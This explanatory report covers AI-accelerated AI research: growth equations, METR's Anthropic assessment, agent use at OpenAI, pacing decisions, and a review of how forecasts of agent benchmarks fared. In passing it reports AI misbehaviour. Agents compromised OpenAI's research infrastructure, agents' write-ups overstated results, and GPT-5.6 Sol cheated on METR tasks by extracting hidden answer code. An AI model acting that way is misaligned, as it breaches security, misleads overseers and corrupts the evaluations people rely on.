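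Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, gives algorithms even more weight. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders have typically overestimated its training compute. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released in early 2023, are about 2 × 10^25 operations, so these Claude models used at most about five times as much compute. If compute had grown 3.5-fold a year, they would have used about 40 times as much.

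The comparison is rough because it involves two companies and "most" leaves room for a few much larger models. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's figures. But a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likewise thought that gains in compute efficiency, rather than more compute, were a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers use it to find better algorithms.

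### When agents do the research

Agents can themselves help to raise A. If they write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, better algorithms produce better agents, which find the next improvements sooner. A simple equation shows when this loop outpaces an exponential:

growth rate of A = a × R^λ / A^β

Here R is research effort and a is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. While people do the research, R grows through hiring. If R grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows steadily at λ/β times that rate, which is one way to get a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

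Now suppose agents do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Algorithms that are twice as efficient let the company run twice as many agents, so R rises in proportion to A. In suitable units, R equals A:

growth rate of A = a × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and the line on the chart curves upward. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows.

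Suppose the first doubling of A takes six months, and each doubling lets agents work through research problems 1.5 times as fast. If each new doubling takes 1.3 times as much work as the last, the second takes 5.2 months and the third 4.5. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 45 months, so some limit missing from the equation would have to stop the process first. If each doubling takes 1.7 times as much work as the last, the second takes 6.8 months and the third 7.7.

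Growth outpaces an exponential when λ/β, which forecasters usually write as r, is above 1. They often estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought examines a flaw in this estimate in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, where they help little. Companies have kept enlarging their training runs, which makes these algorithms look better than they would on a fixed stock of chips.

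In one of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations. Matching it with 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26, a gain of 3.3 times. But at the previous year's scale of 10^25 operations, the new algorithms would have matched only what the old ones could do with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson thinks the correction is small for the way companies probably measure progress, but it could still matter a great deal if r is close to 1. In this example the correct growth rate is about a quarter lower, which would turn an r of 1.2 into 0.9.

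A company's progress can also speed up for a while when r is below 1. If agents suddenly make its researchers several times as productive, A immediately grows faster, then its growth gradually slows as the easier improvements run out. A measured acceleration therefore doesn't by itself show that the loop will run away.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best evidence that the loop has started. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3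 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, its models' scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

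The case that the trend has sped up depends heavily on a few recent models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's released models could fit a steady pace with a single jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models. Unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. A LessWrong user redrew METR's chart several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times the earlier one. Benjamin Todd had noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos might owe its strength to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat.

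METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

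Time horizons only weakly support the claim that the pace of progress has doubled. If it had doubled everywhere, METR's doubling time would have fallen from 4.3 months in January to about 2.2. In November METR measured 3.6 months, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.9, which only just includes 2.2. The claim and METR's measurement can both be right if Anthropic's unreleased models have improved faster than the best public models.

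Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was not involved in the assessment, worked out what doubling the pace would require of researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) gives the argument in three steps.

1. Training compute has not sped up, so algorithms must supply all the extra growth. If they normally account for two thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total.
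2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as their own time. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, and a 2.5-fold speed-up takes about 6 times as much. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra gets 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's guess for the present is about 10 times.

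Anthropic staff informally reported a figure of about 12. Their agreement with the estimate deserves little weight, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The estimate also depends on how much more compute researchers now have for experiments. Karthik Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45, and puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

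If labour and R&D compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so the correction reduces METR's 80% to 44%. METR is confident about training compute, but compute for experiments can grow at a different rate. One could still credit AI with the whole gain if its help made the extra compute worth buying. Tadepalli's distinction matters for forecasting, however, because the number of agents can grow much faster than the supply of chips. If experiments need chips in roughly fixed proportion to ideas, the loop can't run much faster than the company can get more chips.

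### How much researchers at OpenAI use agents

According to figures OpenAI published in September 2026, its median researcher, ranked by agent use, went from using agents only modestly at the start of the year to using more than $600 worth a day by mid-August, at the prices customers pay. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 worth a day. Across the research organisation, agents ran for less total time than humans worked until June, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day. Luke Emberson of Epoch AI fitted a trend to OpenAI's data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

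These figures measure how much researchers use agents, and output may have grown much less. If an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's, which is a generous assumption, labour would be 4.1 times what it was without agents. Under Cotra's assumptions, algorithms would improve about twice as fast and AI capabilities about 1.7 times as fast. The true effect is probably smaller, also because agents' running time includes time spent waiting for programs to finish.

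OpenAI found some signs that agents were helping its researchers. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since records began in January 2025, though available compute had also grown. Fewer researchers asked colleagues for technical support, and one team stopped holding office hours. But high-level planning made up very little of the text agents produced, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, because the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time.

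### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, has built the feedback loop into a forecasting model. The model first predicts when agents will automate coding, then when they will acquire research taste (the judgement to choose worthwhile experiments), and then how quickly automated research will lead to superintelligence. Throughout, it tracks effective compute, which grows faster as AI contributes more to research.

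The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this would require. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead call this method serviceable but weak in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases.

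The team now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. It projects the growth of uplift minus 1, which is zero when AI gives no help. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, uplift minus 1 is 0.5. Doubling that to 1 makes them twice as fast, and doubling it again to 2 makes them three times as fast. Uplift is closer to what matters for the loop than a test score is, but outsiders have trouble measuring it, and engineers' own estimates may be badly wrong.

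METR's assessment sharply changed the forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by 1.7 times, about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The team also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

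The 1.7 assumes that AI accounts for 80% of METR's estimated speed-up. If the pace is now 1.9 times what it was, AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. But METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so AI's contribution could be a factor of anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the low end falls within his forecast. Lifland and colleagues say they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. A mistake in METR's estimate would matter more, and most of the evidence behind that estimate is secret.

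### Running short of compute

Progress from reinforcement learning could slow once it takes up a large share of training compute. Suppose it starts at 1%, and a company increases the compute it spends on reinforcement learning tenfold a year while total training compute grows 3.5-fold. The share rises to about 3%, 8%, 23% and 67% over four years, and would pass 100% in the fifth. Reinforcement learning compute can then grow only as fast as total training compute. If its rapid growth caused the faster progress since 2024, the doubling time could rise back towards seven months.

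METR's November estimate shows no such slowdown yet. Outsiders can't tell how close companies are to the limit, and a better algorithm could get more out of the same compute. But the argument is a reason to doubt that the post-2024 pace is permanent, even if nothing goes wrong.

Whitfill and colleagues argue more generally that slower compute growth would eventually slow algorithmic progress too, because investment in compute also pays for the experiments that improve algorithms. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, from which they derive that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. If compute grew at half its usual logarithmic rate, a 3.6-month doubling time would become 7.2 months. Under OpenAI's compute projections, their model predicts that agents will reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend they used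 had simply continued.

That result depends on ruling out the feedback loop, because algorithmic progress in their model can't keep accelerating without more compute. METR found that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against strict proportionality. That evidence would be weaker if, as Tadepalli suspects, compute for experiments grew faster. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who initially put measurable progress at 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, also expect growth in training compute and human labour to slow, but they think AI's contribution to research will more than make up for it (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

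### Work that agents can't speed up

Suppose agents can do half of a ten-day research job three times as fast, and people do the other half at the usual speed. The agents' half shrinks from 5 days to 1.7, so the job takes 6.7 days, and tripling the speed of half the work has made the whole only 1.5 times as fast. Even if the agents needed no time at all, the job would take five days. In general, if a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by

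1 / (1 − f + f/s)

*My picture of the present in AI* concludes that making engineers 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one of the inputs to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of progress.

The formula also casts doubt on Cotra's estimate. For researchers to work ten times as fast overall, tasks that still go at human speed can have taken up at most a tenth of their former working time, however good the agents are. That is hard to reconcile with the amount of planning and supervision people still do at OpenAI. Researchers can loosen this limit by changing how they work, for instance by running twenty small experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, but that again takes compute.

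The work left to automate is mostly judgement. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

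In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one for *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain after experiments that cost thousands of dollars. Their write-ups also overstated the results, so someone has to check them. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

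In July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from human researchers' unpublished work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that the agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the same kind of test, attributes the agents' limits to a lack of creativity and judgement. It predicts faster progress on narrow tasks with checkable results, such as making software more efficient, but not explosive progress overall. The essay leaves open how quickly better training could remove the limits.

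One training method and two research questions are a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since. These tests also measure whether agents can replace researchers, but agents can speed up progress well before that by helping researchers. The results are compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic. They are stronger evidence against forecasts that need agents to take over the remaining work within a year, because the agents failed at the parts that would limit progress if people still had to do them.

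*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too, so readers can't tell whether METR looked at research judgement, chips or something else.

### Slowing down on purpose

Companies can also choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, so it could improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

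In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that a six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or roughly 5–7% of the delay. Delaying one training run has little effect if researchers keep improving the algorithms in the meantime, because the run can then use those improvements.

At OpenAI that summer, a broad shutdown slowed research much more than a restriction on one class of models, which left researchers free to move compute to other models. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply. On 7 August, it restricted work on one class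 of models, Astra, because of possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, Astra's share of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but researchers offset about 85% of that drop by moving chips to other models.

Effective pacing would therefore have to cover the research around a training run. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Westover and Sheffield propose limiting the total compute that companies use to improve capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than leave a loophole. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Such limits would cover gains from better algorithms as well as from more compute. But a company could stay within a loss limit and still make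 its agents much better through reinforcement learning, which does not affect pretraining loss.

### What each side expects in 2027

Expectations for 2027 vary widely, mostly because people disagree about whether research can keep speeding up without a matching increase in compute and human judgement.

| Source | Main reason | Expectation for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI already speeds up research by about 1.7 times, and the effect grows | AI that can replace the best human researchers, barring a deliberate slowdown |
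| Cotra | Acceleration may compound | Superintelligence by about November, on a naive extrapolation |
| METR's time-horizon trend | Horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months | A 200-hour horizon in July |
| Tadepalli | Much of the speed-up comes from R&D compute | No date, but further acceleration depends heavily on more R&D compute |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Horizons grow in proportion to compute | No acceleration from software alone, and a slower trend if compute growth slows |
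| *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* | Agents lack creativity and judgement | No date, but faster progress on narrow tasks and no general explosion |

Other forecasts fall near the top of this range. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads, and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

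The trend line can partly distinguish between these views. METR's line passes through roughly 48 hours in December 2026. A year later it would reach about 480 hours at the present pace, about 160 if the doubling time returned to seven months, or about 4,900 if the pace doubled again. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 12. With measurements that rough, the result for one new model at the end of 2027 could show a large acceleration, but it could not be used to distinguish the present pace from a return to the seven-month doubling time.

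## How numerical forecasts of agent progress have fared

Unlike forecasters in spring 2023, those in 2025 could extrapolate from past results on SWE-bench, METR's time horizons and several other tests. Some forecast a specific figure for a specific date, and enough of those dates have passed, or nearly passed, to check the forecasts.

### From a release date to a test score

Agent tests were so new in early 2025 that there were very few best scores to fit a curve through. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) instead predicted the general ability of future models, which had been measured for longer in earlier models, and then estimated what score an agent of that ability would get.

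1. They took the models that were the best available when they came out and fitted a straight line to their ability over time, z = c·x + d, where x is the release date and z is ability.
2. They took every model with both an ability rating and a score on the test, and fitted a sigmoid, the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR uses: y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·z + b))), where y is the share of tasks solved.
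3. They read the ability of the best model at a future date off the line, and used the curve to convert it into a score.

Ability here means a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Suppose the best rating rises by 120 points a year, and each 40-point rise doubles an agent's odds of solving a task (both numbers are invented). An agent that solves half the tasks today has odds of 1 to 1. In a year the odds are 8 to 1, a success rate of 89%, and in two years they are 64 to 1, or 98%. The same gain in ability adds 39 percentage points to the success rate in the first year and fewer than 10 in the second.

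Pimpale and colleagues compared six versions of this method. Each version started from either the release date or the compute used in training, and predicted the test score directly, through Elo, or through PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results on several benchmarks. They judged the versions by backtesting, which means forecasting the past with only the data available at the time. They sorted 38 models by date into four groups and, to predict each group after the first, fitted each version to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for the best models, in percentage points.

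| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from the date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best versions start from the date, perhaps because the date reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. The team chose Elo for its agent forecasts, although PC-1 had done slightly better, because almost every leading model has an Elo rating. The backtest only modestly supports those forecasts, because it used six benchmarks for language models and none for agents. Some of its test periods also lasted only two months, while the forecasts extended almost a year ahead.

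The team then predicted January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench's research problems, and Cybench's problems from professional hacking contests. One forecast assumed a simple scaffold, and the other assumed the best published scaffolds. A RE-Bench score of 0 matches the code the agent starts with, and a score of 1 matches human experts. The results come from Epoch AI's review of predictions for 2025.

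| Test | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best scaffolds | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast for the best scaffolds was 6 points too high, within the backtest's typical error. On Cybench it was 16 points too low. The RE-Bench forecast was much too low, partly because it used runs in which METR had made little effort to get the best performance from the models. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that progress might be faster than they predicted, because nearly all their data came from models not trained in long reasoning. The Cybench and RE-Bench results fit that warning, but the SWE-bench Verified result doesn't.

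They also predicted when agents would match the experts on RE-Bench. Their best guess was December 2026, about a year too late. The true date fell inside their 95% interval, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the interval spanned nearly eight years, from August 2025 to May 2033.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, asked people to predict the state of AI a year later. Of the 421 people who submitted forecasts, most had some experience in AI, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

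Survey respondents' median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, almost exactly right. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but the close match was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

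The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, again too high. Epoch AI had run many models on this test, and together they had solved only 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to do better than all of them combined to reach 88%. The median forecast for Cybench was 62%, which was 20 points too low. Some respondents had expected companies not to disclose high scores in hacking.

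The largest miss was on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the starting point, but part of that figure dated from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The forecasters expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the survey's figure, and it grew about 4.8-fold from the true one. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated starting point accounts for about half of the error.

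This survey and Pimpale's team covered three of the same tests for nearly the same date, allowing a rare direct comparison of judgement with a formula. Their forecasts differed by only 1 point on SWE-bench Verified and 4 on Cybench, and erred in the same direction on both. The survey respondents were far more accurate than the formula on RE-Bench.

### AI 2027 after its first year

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contained many dated figures, and in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded those for 2025. They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means exactly on schedule. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion at publication and reached $500 billion in June 2025 in the scenario, but in October in reality. The increase took six months instead of about two, a pace of about a third.

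The overall figure, 65% of the predicted pace, depends on the averaging method. The graders averaged the predictions within categories such as compute and revenue, then averaged across the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%, because seven of them concern compute, which grew mostly on schedule. The graders' choice was sensible, since they care more about what AI can do than about how many chips it uses. But the other figures are also defensible, so a critic and a supporter could cite different numbers from the same grades.

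The same problem is more pronounced for the time horizon. The graph first published with the scenario contained an error. The 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model behind the scenario.

In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The speed-up of AI research also lagged behind the scenario, mainly because the authors later lowered their estimate of how much AI had helped in early 2025. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

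### Forecasts of the time horizon

Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, with the 50% time horizon reaching 8 hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress had been somewhat but not much faster than the historical rate, and he predicted a doubling about every 170 days for the next two years. He also lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

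By the following April he had reversed that revision, after several models in a row exceeded his expectations. Redwood Research published his new estimate of a little under 30%. He also found that he had underestimated agents' horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected these horizons to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but the ratio now looked more like 20. Agents can write their own tests for such work and keep correcting the program until it passes, so an occasional bad decision does little harm.

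Late in 2025, when the longest measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, a METR employee polled colleagues on how long it would be by the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. Only 10 to 12 people answered each question. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, these averages correspond to a median of about 22 hours. A reader objected that the forecast was far above the trend.

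On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the same date, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of about 5 hours. Extending the long-run trend from there gave a little under 20 hours, which she raised because recent progress might have been faster. Seven weeks later she called the forecast much too conservative. METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and the model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software tasks at least once. She now guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it was still possible to measure time horizons that long.

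METR's latest results are from 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a working week. That is close to the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and at about the 81st percentile of the curve fitted to the METR poll. Both forecasts were too low by a factor of 1.7 or 1.8, but the result was not extreme under either.

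Cotra's revised forecast of 100 hours looks worse than her original 24, which is closer to 40 on a logarithmic scale. Opus 4.6's 12 hours was probably too high a starting point, since METR's newer trend line gives only about 7, and extending the trend from 12 would have carried the error through to December. But she had other reasons for the revision, including agents that had written a browser and a C compiler. METR has also changed its tasks since then, and the year has a few weeks left.

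How evaluators score cheating can change the measured result by more than the error in any of these forecasts. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run in its standard scaffold. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
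|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If this had been the last model of the year, a forecast of 24 hours would have been double the result under one rule for counting cheating and a third of it under another.

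### Too high or too low?

In the table below, "high" means the forecaster expected more or faster progress than happened. Results for the end of 2026 are provisional and use METR's November figures.

| Forecast | Quantity | Predicted | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | High |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Cybench, January 2026 | 66% | 82% | Low |
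| Pimpale and colleagues | RE-Bench, January 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 | Low |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | High |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Low |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Low |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
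| AI Digest survey | Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Low |
| AI Digest survey | Americans who call technology the top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | High |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | High |
| *AI 2027* | OpenAI's revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly low |
| *AI 2027* | OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | High |
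| Greenblatt's fast case | Time horizon, August 2025 | 8 hours | 2 h 17 min | High |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Doubling time | 170 days | About 110 days | Low |
| METR staff | Time horizon, end of 2026 | About 22 hours | About 40 hours | Low |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours | Low |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Time horizon, end of 2026 | Over 100 hours | About 40 hours | High |

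These forecasts give some support to the first half of the common view that forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate its effects in the real world. All three forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, but those for the other tests were either about right or too low. Since three forecasts of one test can share the same mistake, SWE-bench Verified looks like an exception, probably because scores there were already close to their practical limit.

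The second half fails for revenue, which grew faster than either group expected, but holds for public concern and for the speed-up of research in *AI 2027*. "Real-world effects" covers too many things for a single rule, because customers can start paying for an agent within days of its release, while public opinion and the organisation of a laboratory change more slowly. Cotra's own forecasts for 2025 reversed the pattern. She overestimated nearly every benchmark and expected about $17 billion in revenue, but still placed third among the 421 forecasters.

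Several of these forecasters also moved too far in response to the latest model. People who answered just after o3 overestimated progress on FrontierMath. Greenblatt slowed his forecast after GPT-5 and then had to speed it up. AI Futures Project moved its *AI 2027* dates later during 2025, and by April 2026 it had moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Cotra's March revision may be another case. However, these examples are easy to pick out afterwards, and revisions that turned out well attract less notice.

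### Are these forecasters well calibrated?

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. For numerical forecasts, about 80% of their 80% intervals should contain the true value. Calibration is different from precision. If someone always gave intervals as wide as the one for RE-Bench, the intervals would rarely miss the true value but would usually be too wide to be useful.

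Some participants in the AI Digest survey gave 80% intervals. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the result, close to the 80% expected from good calibration. For revenue, only 58% did. These percentages are limited evidence of calibration because they mostly compare different people's forecasts of the same event. For example, all 149 RE-Bench intervals depended on a single score, and if Gemini 3 Pro had scored 0.7 instead of 1.13, a large share of them would have missed.

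Even when questions are independent, a small number of them gives little information about a forecaster's calibration. A calibrated forecaster who gives 80% intervals on ten unrelated questions will miss four or more about 12% of the time. An overconfident forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time will still get eight or more right about 17% of the time. The two are about equally likely to score seven out of ten.

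Correlation makes this much worse. If n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are worth 1.8, and no number of them is ever worth more than 2. The forecasts here are closely related. Cotra works at METR, whose staff answered the poll. Nearly everyone used METR's chart, and one surprise, such as faster gains from reinforcement learning, would make them all too low at once. The METR poll's two questions aren't independent either, because any horizon above 32 hours is also above 16.

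Longer records exist for broader predictions about AI. State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. If the forecasts were independent, the 48% hit rate would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. The hit rate doesn't measure calibration unless each forecast has a probability attached, because being right 48% of the time is very good for claims made at 50% but very bad for claims made at 90%.

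The Forecasting Research Institute is building a record of forecasts that may eventually be large enough to judge their accuracy. Its panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in past forecasting contests) and members of the public answers repeated rounds of questions over three years. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes questions about near-term progress on METR's time horizon and about AI's effect on society by 2040. The near-term forecasts can be scored soon, but scoring the forecasts for 2040 will take many years.

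The wording of an early question led the Forecasting Research Institute to misreport the panel's forecasts. The question asked members to predict what share of the panel would later choose each speed of AI progress, but the institute at first presented the answers as probabilities of each speed. A member who was certain that 60% of the panel would choose "moderate" and 40% "rapid" would answer 40% for "rapid", while giving it almost no chance of being the majority view. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the error.

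Conditional forecasts are even harder to score, because nobody can check them unless the condition is met. In a pilot study with the institute, METR (2025) asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters what would follow if certain hypothetical events occurred.

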